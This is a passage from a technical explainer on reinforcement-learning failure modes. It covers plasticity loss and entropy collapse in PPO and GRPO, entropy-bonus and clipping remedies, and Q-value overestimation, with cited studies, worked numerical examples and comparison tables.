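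Sharing all but the output layers between the policy and the critic helped in these two games but hurt in Gravitar. To check that Gravitar's sparse rewards caused the harm, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing then hurt there too.

An independent comparison found little benefit from PFO. In *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots while repeatedly changing the floor's friction or weakening and restoring some of the joints. Over 15 repetitions, PFO's average final return was 2,376 against 2,310 for plain PPO in the joint experiments, and 2,371 against 2,475 in the friction experiments. These results are evidence against PFO as a general cure for lost plasticity, but they do not contradict the finding that it prevents collapse in a fixed game,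 because they measure how well an agent adapts to change. A version of PPO whose critic estimates its own uncertainty did better, with returns of 3,074 and 3,120 for the best variants. Akgül and colleagues did not check whether those uncertainty estimates were calibrated.

Dohare and colleagues tried other remedies on the walking ant. A penalty on large weights reduced the decline but left the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation, which keeps re-initialising a few little-used units, worked better when they combined it with a slight weight penalty.

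### The part played by the optimiser

Another possible cause is Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. By default, the first average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and the second keeps 99.9 per cent, so the divisor responds far more slowly to changes in the gradient.

Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.01 and suddenly becomes 1. After ten steps, Adam's running average of the gradient is about 0.65, but the square root of its running average of the squared gradient is only 0.10. Adam therefore takes steps about 6.5 times their normal size just when the data have changed. If both averages keep 90 per cent of their previous value at each step, the step never exceeds its normal size in this example.

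According to Moalla and colleagues, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood recommended such matched settings in a 2023 workshop paper on policy collapse. Moalla and colleagues tried these settings and also resetting Adam's averages after each batch. On Atari, both changes slowed the growth of the features and raised their rank, but neither prevented collapse. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) describes another change to Adam that avoids overly large updates when gradients grow, and reports better performance for on-policy and off-policy agents. Adam's settings seem to contribute to the problem but not to be its only cause.

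### Value networks deteriorate too

Q-learning agents can deteriorate in the same way. Researchers first described falling feature rank and capacity loss in value networks, and Moalla and colleagues took their measures from that work. DQN and SAC deteriorate faster when they make more updates for each new step of experience, much as PPO does with more passes over each batch. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reduces plasticity loss in QMIX and QPLEX, two value-based methods for teams of agents, by restoring neurons that have stopped changing.

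The symptoms would differ in a Q-learning agent. If all of a Q-network's features died, it would output the same four values for every Breakout screen, and the agent would always take the same action apart from its random moves. Tracking policy entropy would not help detect this in advance, because the exploration rate ε sets that entropy.

### Later work complicates the diagnosis

With continuous actions, entropy and plasticity may be harder to separate. A PPO agent that controls a robot usually draws each action from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ determines its entropy. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal and experimental link between σ and plasticity loss. In Moalla and colleagues' MuJoCo runs, the policy's variation across states sometimes dropped and sometimes increased sharply, so the pattern of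 high entropy and no variation better describes agents with discrete actions.

Counting inactive neurons can also be misleading. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that networks trained by evolutionary search had a steady share of dormant units, and that an untrained network of the same shape had just as many when given the same states. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which counts a neuron as lost only if both its output and its gradient are zero.

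A network can have a high feature rank even when many of its neurons are dormant. In the drone simulations of *PRIME* (2026), a multi-agent version of PPO kept the highest rank of the methods compared, about 8 to 10, although roughly 40 per cent of its neurons were dormant. The paper suggests that noisy activations inflated the rank without improving the policy.

### When low entropy does the damage

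In some language-model training, low entropy can remove the learning signal. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, samples a group of answers to the same problem, assigns each a reward, and subtracts the group's average reward to get the advantages. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Let p be the chance that one answer is correct and g the group size. The expected variance of rewards within a group is

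p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

and the chance that all rewards are identical is (1 − p)^g + p^g. For groups of eight:

| Success rate p | Expected variance of rewards | Groups with no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 7/8 = 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.98 × 7/8 = 0.017 | 85% |

More than half of the groups are useless when the success rate is below 0.083. Doubling the group size roughly halves this threshold.

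Aphale and Liu tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model. They trained it to imitate worked solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, then ran GRPO from each of five checkpoints with three seeds. Before GRPO, more imitation raised the share of single answers that were correct from 0.151 to 0.187 and lowered the entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. The ranking of the checkpoints reversed during GRPO. Peak pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct, was 0.806 from the least-trained checkpoint and 0.481 from the most-trained one. In one run from the most-trained checkpoint, the share of single answers that were correct fell to 0.020 by step 200, and pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176 before recovering to 0.331.

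The damage looks smaller in the fuller evaluation, which used 128 samples per problem instead of 20. After GRPO, pass@10 was 0.597 for the least-trained checkpoint and 0.553 for the most-trained. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates between 0.351 and 0.413, well above the threshold, and improved slightly from every checkpoint.

The formula better explains why a model with a very low success rate gets stuck than how the rate became so low. The most-trained checkpoint started with a success rate of 0.187, at which only about 19 per cent of groups have no gradient. Low entropy alone does not account for the fall from 0.187 to 0.020, because near-identical answers can also be correct.

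Aphale and Liu tried to restore entropy with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over the whole vocabulary during imitation training. Entropy rose, but peak pass@10 was only 0.214, the worst result in the study. They suggest that smoothing moves probability away from correct continuations, yet this model's success rate before GRPO was 0.600, the highest of any model. At that rate the formula predicts a variance of 0.21, close to its maximum. They acknowledge that rescuing a collapsed checkpoint would be stronger evidence that lost entropy is the cause.

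*Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) offers some indirect support for the mechanism. The method stores and reuses only groups with mixed rewards, and entropy collapsed later than in a run with more fresh data, at comparable training scores. The method also selects groups in other ways, so the delay may have another cause.

### Telling the failures apart

A reward curve alone is not enough to determine why performance fell. Matloob, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Bounomodes*, trained DQN, A2C and PPO to steer a robot around clusters of anomalies, such as diseased plants in a field. PPO learned fastest at first, but its performance collapsed by the end of both training runs, one for each of two tasks. DQN's did not, and they chose it for their robot. They attribute the instability of PPO and A2C to the high variance of policy-gradient methods, but they did not test this explanation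 or report entropy or feature rank. Lost plasticity would also fit these curves. All three algorithms went through cycles of decline and recovery when training continued for five hours.

The table lists what to look for in each case. The entries for the failing Q-network's entropy and variation follow from how such an agent chooses actions. Aphale and Liu did not measure the two quantities marked "unknown".

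| | Reward | Mean entropy | Variation across states | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful convergence | High and steady | Usually low | High if the task demands different actions | No collapse |
| Premature convergence | Steady, below the best available | Near zero | None if one action wins everywhere, otherwise possibly high | No characteristic change |
| Feature collapse in PPO, discrete actions | Falls and stays low | High | Near zero | Single digits |
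| Vanishing group gradient in GRPO | Stalls or falls, with partial recovery possible | Very low | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feature collapse in a Q-network | Stalls or falls | Set by ε | Near zero | Very low |

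## What keeps a policy from narrowing too early, and at what cost?

The most common remedy for premature convergence is the entropy bonus, which adds a reward for randomness to the training objective. In a single state, the agent then maximises

J = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + τH

where H is the policy's entropy and τ is the weight of the bonus. Giving action a slightly more probability changes J at a rate of Q(a) − τ ln π(a) − τ. At the optimum this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So ln π(a) must equal Q(a)/τ plus a constant, which makes the optimal policy a softmax of the Q-values divided by the bonus weight:

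π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(a′)/τ)

For two actions with values of 1.0 and 0.8, the optimal policies are:

| Bonus weight τ | Probability of the better action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.976 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.910 |

With a bonus, the gap between the two actions' scores stops growing when it reaches the difference in their values divided by τ, so neither probability falls to zero. The agent permanently loses some reward as a result, because it still sometimes chooses the worse action even when it knows both values exactly. The right weight τ also depends on the size of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimal policy just as dividing τ by ten would.

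The entropy bonus helps a narrow policy to recover. In the plain gradient, it has the same effect as adding −τ[ln π(a) + H] to each action's advantage, which favours rare actions over common ones. The Breakout agent, for example, moves left with probability 0.97 in the state where left brings 1 and right brings 2. With τ = 0.1, the bonus raises the advantage of moving right from 1.01 to 1.45 and lowers that of moving left from +0.010 to −0.004. The average update then raises the probability of moving right by about 180 millionths per unit of step size, compared with 8 millionths without the bonus. The lasting loss of reward is tiny here, since the optimal policy under this bonus still moves right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

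### A benefit that is not exploration

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) found that the entropy bonus has a benefit unrelated to exploration, which is the usual explanation for why it works. They trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They computed the gradient exactly from the rules of the grid, so the agent needed no samples and could not miss a reward by failing to try it. Even so, about 25 per cent of random starting policies ended at the poorer reward. When they added a bonus and reduced it over the course of training, none did.

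To see why, they nudged the policy's parameters in random directions and recorded how the objective changed. The surface was very flat around the poorer solution, and none of the directions they sampled improved the objective. Once they added the bonus, many directions did.

They then trained simulated robots, setting the standard deviation σ of the actions directly instead of using a bonus. In Hopper and Walker, the more random policies ended with two to eight times the reward of policies trained at σ = 0.1, and the best learning rate was ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. In HalfCheetah, the final reward was similar for all values of σ. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gains to a smoother optimisation landscape, meaning that the objective's slope and curvature vary less as the parameters change. They used simple linear policies, averaged over five seeds, and claim only the broad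 trend. Still, the grid result shows that a higher score with an entropy bonus does not prove that the agent explored more.

### Setting a target for entropy

Choosing τ by hand for every task is laborious. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can adjust it automatically. The programmer picks a target entropy H*, and after each batch the algorithm updates the weight:

τ ← τ − η(H − H*)

The weight rises when the policy's entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

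SAC uses this weight in two places. The policy, or actor, maximises Q-values plus τ times its entropy in the current state. The critic's training target also includes τ times the policy's entropy in the next state, so through bootstrapping, the Q-values come to include a reward for all future randomness. With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and four equally likely actions, this reward alone would give an agent that never scores a point a Q-value of about 13.7.

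SAC works well on robots with continuous actions, but its discrete-action version performs poorly on Atari. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) traced the problem to the critic's entropy term. They removed that term but kept the actor's, along with the automatically tuned entropy weight. Over 20 Atari games with five seeds each, the modified agent did much better than the default. It scored 0.92, against 0.78 for DQN and 0.68 for PPO, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

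The default version's policy entropy collapsed in two of the four games examined closely, Alien and BeamRider, where its rewards were also poor. This is only a correlation, but the effects of two changes hint at the cause. Removing the critic's entropy term prevented the collapse, and adjusting the entropy weight more slowly also improved performance. However, the critic's term did no harm when Asad and colleagues used a fixed weight tuned for each game.

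The problem therefore seems to come from combining the critic's entropy term with a weight that keeps changing, possibly because each change in the weight shifts the critic's targets. In the example above, halving τ would lower the correct Q-value by almost 7 even though nothing in the game had changed. The repaired agent did well with a fixed entropy target, and taking the lower of two Q-estimates did not hurt it either, although earlier researchers had blamed one or the other.

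Discrete SAC is off-policy and trains on a million stored transitions, yet its policy can still lose its entropy. A replay memory preserves varied experience but doesn't stop the policy from becoming deterministic. Whether a method is on-policy or off-policy therefore doesn't fully determine whether its agent narrows too early.

Asad and colleagues also tried removing both entropy terms. With one gradient step per policy update, entropy dropped sharply in every method they tested and scores fell to about zero. With ten steps, the methods that keep each new policy close to the previous one retained more entropy and scored between 0.63 and 1.12. Discrete SAC, which does not limit policy changes in this way, still scored near zero. So limiting the size of policy changes can replace an entropy bonus, at least in these games, but the extra steps lengthened a run from about 12 hours to 32.

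### Unequal limits on likely and unlikely actions

PPO restrains policy changes through clipping, but clipping favours actions that are already likely. With the usual limit of 0.2 on how far the probability ratio can move from 1, a positive advantage can raise a likely action's probability from 0.8 to 0.96 in one round of updates before its gradient stops, but a rare action's probability only from 0.01 to 0.012. The rare action would need at least 22 such rounds to reach 0.5, even with a positive advantage in every one.

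*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits a remedy called Clip-Higher to DAPO, a 2025 training system for language models. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. With an upper limit of 0.28, for example, the rare action could reach a probability of 0.5 in 16 rounds. DAPO's developers reported a higher score on AIME problems than an earlier system's, in half the training steps. DAPO also changed how it selects training problems, so this result does not isolate the effect of Clip-Higher.

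A higher limit helps only with actions that the agent samples. If the agent draws eight samples in a state, an action with probability 0.01 has about an 8 per cent chance of being among them.

Cui and colleagues, who popularised the covariance law of entropy, proposed limits based on covariance instead of on the probability ratio. For a single state, each sampled action contributes

(ln π(a) + H) A(a)

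to the covariance that drives entropy down. Their Clip-Cov method drops the gradient for a random selection of tokens with high contributions. KL-Cov keeps those gradients but adds a penalty for moving away from the old policy on the tokens with the highest contributions.

These limits also slow some useful learning. In the earlier three-action example, the agent strongly prefers Y to the better action X, and Z earns nothing. A sample of Y contributes 0.025 to the covariance, and a sample of Z contributes 1.30, because making a rare, bad action even rarer lowers entropy quickly. A covariance limit would therefore act on Z first. But the agent only starts to move from Y to X once Z has become much rarer, so limiting updates to Z could delay that move.

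### Adding randomness only among plausible tokens

An entropy bonus that works in Atari can do serious damage in a language model, and the softmax formula shows one reason. Suppose one action is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the entropy weight τ is 0.1. With four actions, the good one has a probability of 99.99 per cent. A language model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, so the good one has a probability of only 13 per cent, because the tiny probabilities of the bad tokens add up to 87 per cent. A smaller weight raises the good token's probability. But the effect depends on the weight relative to the gap in value, and that gap is small when the model is likely to go wrong later anyway.

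Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that the damage grows with the length of the answer. If a share ε of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, and one invalid token ruins the answer, an answer of T tokens stays valid with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, this is 97 per cent after 32 tokens, 60 per cent after 512 and 0.03 per cent after 8,192. The calculation is pessimistic, since models can sometimes recover from a bad token.

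They tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, under different length limits. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. With a limit of 512, even 0.0001 no longer helped, and a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 64.1 percentage points, to almost zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, every weight they tried lowered accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

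Their alternative, Trust Region Entropy (TRE), computes the bonus only over the model's most likely tokens. TRE-K uses the top two. TRE-P uses the smallest set of tokens that holds 99 per cent of the probability, so it adds nothing when a single token holds that much. The table compares both with plain PPO. Peak probability is the average probability of the model's most likely token, and the values are approximate.

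| | MATH accuracy | MATH peak probability | Countdown accuracy | Countdown peak probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0% | 0.99 | 64.1% | 0.99 |
| TRE-K | 58.3% | 0.96 | 66.3% | Drops to 0.67 in mid-training |
| TRE-P | 58.3% | 0.92 | 67.0% | 0.90 |

PPO with a plain bonus weighted at 0.001 scored 56.6 per cent on MATH and 63.2 on Countdown, slightly below PPO without a bonus. KL-Cov scored 58.2 and 66.5, so TRE has almost no lead over it at this size. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the lead on Countdown was larger: TRE-P scored 75.3 per cent and KL-Cov 73.4. On a third task, where a learned reward model scored the helpfulness of answers, the peak probability was about 0.88 with PPO and 0.80 with either version of TRE.

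A peak probability of 0.99 shows concentration, but not necessarily the overconfidence that Huang and colleagues see in it, because many tokens in a correct solution have no sensible alternative and a good model should be nearly certain of those. Lowering the peak is also not enough to improve accuracy. When the researchers rewarded the model for giving less probability to its top token, Countdown accuracy fell to 60.8 per cent. Which tokens gain probability seems to matter more than how much the top one loses.

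Because TRE is restricted to plausible tokens, it does not help the right token when the model gives that token almost no probability.

### Waiting for a collapse before intervening

A constant bonus keeps encouraging randomness even when the policy should become more certain. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, therefore increased the bonus only after detecting a collapse. They were training a nine-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and web pages, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. They argue that such an agent explores enough early in training, and that extra pressure towards randomness would stop it from exploiting its first successes.

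Their rule compares moving averages of the entropy, H̄, and of the answer score, ā, at update u with their values w updates earlier. It counts as a collapse if both of these conditions hold for several checks in a row:

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H

|ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

The rule triggers when entropy has fallen by at least a set amount while the score has barely changed. It does not trigger if the score rises as entropy falls. When it triggers, the system restores the model and the optimiser from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, then resumes training with an entropy weight of 0.005 and a learning rate reduced from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

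In their main run, Tai and colleagues returned to step 20 and trained to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation. But they changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The final validation score of 42.3 per cent also came from a test with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use. The same benchmark gave 35.7 per cent with a limit of 50. Rolling back is also slow, since generating the data for one step took about 25 minutes on average during most of the run.

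A more basic limitation is that the rule doesn't distinguish premature convergence from success, since entropy also falls and the score also levels off when an agent has found the best possible behaviour. The rollback provides a test, because if the score then climbs past the earlier plateau, that plateau was premature. The rule would also miss a collapse in which reward falls while entropy stays high.

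It is easy to add too much randomness. Verma documents five versions of a search agent built on a four-billion-parameter model. The first suffered an entropy collapse. The second and third overcorrected, and their entropy exploded. Verma describes high-entropy outputs as varied but incoherent, because the model cannot stay with a good approach long enough to build on it. In the fourth version, Clip-Higher was not enough on its own. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy oscillated less and less until it settled in a usable range.

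This is one practitioner's record. Verma also revised the agent's reward across the same versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the entropy controls. The first evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, so the margin of error was around 16 percentage points. The fifth version was still the best with 500 questions per dataset, but its average score was 30.8 per cent in one such evaluation and 23.1 per cent in another, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

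### What forced randomness leaves out

None of these methods tracks how much evidence the agent has about each action, since they use only probabilities, advantages, entropy and reward.

Suppose an agent with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.1 correctly values one action at 1.0. It has tried a second action thousands of times and values it at 0.8. The optimal policy under the bonus still chooses the second action 12 per cent of the time, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn about it. Now suppose the agent has tried the second action only once, had bad luck, and values it at 0.2. The policy then chooses it 0.03 per cent of the time, although a few more tries could show that it is the better action. The familiar action therefore gets about 350 times as many trials as the unfamiliar one. To favour the unfamiliar action, the agent would need an estimate of how uncertain each value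 is.

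## How does a Q-learning agent come to hold wrong values and still play well?

A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it can play well even if all its estimates are far too high, as long as the best action still ranks first. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the agent values them at 25 and 23. It picks the better action but overestimates the return by a factor of two and a half. Such errors can come from the maximum in the Q-learning target, from actions that the training data do not cover, or from feedback between estimates that share a network.

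### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The Q-learning target contains the highest estimated value in the next state. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an action is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. Suppose a state offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 on average. With four actions it would be 1.03, and with two 0.56.

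Overestimation can occur even when the errors aren't independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if a state has m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is a third. The source of the errors doesn't matter either. In their examples, overestimation occurred both with curves too simple to fit the true values and with curves that fitted the sampled states perfectly but went wrong between them.

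Bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states. For example, suppose a game has ten decisions in a row, each among ten actions, and never gives a reward. If every estimate equals its average target plus its own standard normal error, the highest estimate at the last decision is 1.54 too high on average. With γ = 0.99, the targets for the decision before it are therefore 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 too high, and taking the highest estimate there adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.06. By the first decision, the overestimate has grown to 14.7. This calculation assumes that the errors never average out. They would average out in a table if the learning rate shrinks properly, but a network's errors can persist.

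### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experience. When it updates Q₁, it picks the next action with Q₁ but takes that action's value from Q₂:

target = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest estimate. In the ten-action example, the chosen action probably has a large positive error in Q₁, but its error in Q₂ is independent and averages zero, so the overestimate disappears.

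Double Q-learning can underestimate when the actions differ in value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors. The ordinary maximum of the estimates averages 1.20. Double Q-learning picks the worse action 24 per cent of the time, so its estimate averages 0.76. This is below the best action's value of 1, but it equals what an agent choosing by Q₁ would receive on average.

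Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced Double DQN, which applies this idea without adding a network. DQN already has a target network, a frozen copy of its main network, so Double DQN chooses actions with the main network and evaluates them with the copy. To measure the effect, the researchers trained both agents on 49 Atari games, averaged the predicted values over long evaluation runs, and compared them with the discounted returns that the trained agents actually earned. DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions rose sharply during training as scores fell. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

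Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the returns. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100 per cent, its median score was 115 per cent, compared with 94 for DQN, even though the settings had been tuned for DQN. On Centipede, however, it scored 21 per cent and DQN scored 63.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where neither DQN nor Double DQN had scored a point in the 2015 experiments. They argue that Double DQN still overestimates because the frozen copy is an old version of the main network and shares most of its errors. Right after the copy is updated, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's.

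Their own method trains two Q-functions on separate batches of stored experience, and each evaluates the other's choices. The two share all the hidden layers of one network. Compared with Double DQN, the method reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, improved play in 47, and raised the aggregate score by 31 per cent. Each Q-function received half as many updates per step of play as Double DQN's, which might have explained the smaller overestimate, but it remained smaller in an 11-game test that doubled the updates.

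Further separation lowered the agent's value estimates without improving its play. With two entirely separate networks, the agent often underestimated values, and its advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23 per cent. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own replay memory, the estimates fell further and performance dropped substantially. They suggest that training on separate data requires each network to generalise more, and conclude that less overestimation does not necessarily mean better play.

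### Values for actions that the data do not cover

A Q-network outputs a value for every action in every state, including actions never tried there. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the errors in the values of untried actions extrapolation error. An untried action's value enters the training target whenever it is the highest estimate in the next state.

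They demonstrated the problem with DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG is a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, in which a policy network learns to output the action the Q-network values most. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent gathered a million steps of experience, and a second learned from that experience without ever acting.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same stored data, which only the first agent's actions had produced. The first agent had stable value estimates and performed far better in every trial, while the second agent's estimates diverged. Since the data were identical, the difference must come from whose actions they recorded. When the first agent made the data more varied by exploring with large random deviations, the second still had unstable values and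 performed worse. In the last experiment, the data came from a trained expert. The second agent soon moved to actions that the expert had not taken, because its Q-network gave them high values, and it failed to learn the task.

Acting helps an agent correct its overestimates. Suppose moving left is worth 5, and the agent values it correctly. Moving right is worth 3, but the network's estimate is 7. An agent that acts will move right, receive less than it predicted, and correct the estimate. If each try closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap, the estimate falls below 5 after seven tries, and the agent goes back to moving left. An agent learning from a fixed dataset that contains no moves to the right keeps the estimate of 7. The error also spreads to the preceding state, whose target now contains 0.99 × 7 instead of 0.99 × 5.

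Acting corrects underestimates much more slowly than overestimates, because the agent tends to choose the actions it overestimates and so gets the experience that corrects them. Suppose moving right is worth 7 but the agent's estimate is 3. Seven tries are again enough to reverse the order, but the agent now moves right only when it acts at random. With four actions and ε = 0.1, that happens in 2.5 per cent of visits to the state, so seven tries take about 280 visits. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help an acting agent by drawing it to places it knows little about.

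The same failure appears on Atari, where the actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on fixed data from a single policy and found that they did worse than both an ordinary DQN agent and the policy that gathered the data. The best-performing algorithms also had stable value estimates.

### Penalising unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deliberately lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error between estimate and target. For each state in the data it is:

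α [ ln Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over the actions in the data ]

The first term is close to the highest Q-value, so reducing it lowers the highest estimates. The second term raises the estimates of actions in the data. In the example above, left has an estimate of 5 and right has 7. Suppose these are the only two actions and every move in the data is to the left. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one update changes the estimates to about 5.09 and 6.91. The squared error then pulls left back towards 5, because the data include its results. The data include no results for right, so the squared error does not pull its estimate back up, and it keeps falling until left is ahead.

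If α is large enough, the value that CQL predicts for its policy is provably no higher than the true one, at least when values are stored in a table or computed by some simple networks. Kumar and colleagues checked this with deep networks by subtracting each trained policy's true value from its predicted value. The table shows the results on three Hopper datasets. Two columns use the lowest estimate from several critics, and BEAR keeps the new policy close to the data.

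| Dataset | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7.5 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4.3 |

CQL also played better in many cases. Trained on 1 per cent of the experience from a DQN run on Breakout, it scored 61, compared with 11 for the better of the two alternatives.

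A low estimate is safer than one that is trillions too high, but it isn't calibrated. CQL's predictions for the same robot were between 7.5 and 43 too low, and the agent has no measure of the error. On the medium dataset, BEAR's overestimate was closer to the true value than CQL's underestimate.

Nor does the size of the shortfall track how much evidence the agent has. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it, in the absence of approximation error, with a standard measure of the distance between two policies, the Pearson χ² divergence. For a decision that ends the episode, and with the penalty's weight included, the shortfall is:

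α Σₐ [π(a) − π_data(a)]² / π_data(a)

Suppose 10 per cent of the moves in the data are to the right and the rest are to the left, and the new policy moves right 90 per cent of the time. The formula does not include the number of moves, so the prediction is 7.1α too low whether the data contain ten moves to the right or a hundred thousand. Kumar and colleagues do show that, with more data, a smaller α is enough to guarantee a lower bound.

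The penalty also favours common actions over good ones. In the 2021 paper's experiments with two simulated robots, CQL performed worse as the share of random data mixed with expert data grew.

### Pessimism in recent actor-critic methods

Overestimation also affects actor-critic methods such as SAC, because the actor learns to favour actions that the critic overvalues. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. If an action is worth 0 and both critics have independent standard normal errors, the lower estimate averages −0.56, which offsets some of the actor's bias towards high estimates. The size of the correction depends on how far the two critics differ.

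Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, subtract more when the critics disagree more:

target = r + γ [ Q_min − ασ ]

Here Q_min is the lowest estimate for the next action, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimates. If two critics give 10 and 6, then σ = 2, and with α = 0.2 the bracket is 5.6. If both give 8, the bracket is 8. On six simulated robots, a weight of 0.2 raised average returns by 18.8 per cent over SAC and by 18.5 per cent over TD3, a similar method. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because 0.2 was the best of four weights and the scores average the best result from each of five runs. The algorithm never compares a prediction with the return that followed, although Soffair and Katz describe the method as calibrating the targets.

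Özalp (2026) argues in *Stochastic Actor-Critic* against penalising disagreement between critics, because critics disagree most where data are scarce, and an agent that avoids those places never gets the experience that would resolve the disagreement. Özalp instead uses a single critic that predicts how much its own target varies from one step to the next, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of that variation. Özalp proves that a large enough multiple prevents overestimation, but acknowledges that the proof assumes a bounded distribution while the algorithm uses a normal one.

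The objection applies mainly to agents that can still explore. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot visit unfamiliar states anyway, and it has good reason to avoid relying on them.

### When estimates feed on themselves

Values can also grow without a max operator or noise when an algorithm combines bootstrapping, function approximation (a network or formula that shares parameters between states) and off-policy data. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

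van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with a known example of two states. The only parameter is w. The value of the first state is w, and that of the second, which follows it, is 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. Suppose the agent updates only the first state:

w ← w + η (γ · 2w − w) = w [1 + η(2γ − 1)]

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows from 1 to about 107 after 50 updates and 11,500 after 100. Every update moves the first state's value towards its target but raises the target by nearly twice as much. Updating the second state as often as the agent visits it would pull w back to 0. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that with a linear approximation and data from the current policy, this kind of learning provably converges to a good solution.

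DQN combines all three ingredients, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often it diverges in practice by training variants of it on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, which capped true values at 100, so any higher estimate had to be wrong.

Plain Q-learning without a target network exceeded this limit in 61 per cent of runs, compared with about 10 per cent for Double DQN's target. When plain Q-learning bootstrapped after every step, 94 per cent of runs exceeded the limit, but only 21 per cent did when it added up ten real rewards before bootstrapping. Larger networks made unrealistic values more common in plain Q-learning, but they also produced the best players.

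No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million and later fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way with one more adjustable parameter, so the extra flexibility of a deep network may allow the recovery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that DQN's replay memory and target network make training stable enough in practice but don't remove the danger.

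### Why the score can stay high

Adding the same number to every action's value leaves their order unchanged, so an error that all actions share does not change the agent's choices. In the opening example, where 10 and 8 became 25 and 23, the shared error is 15.

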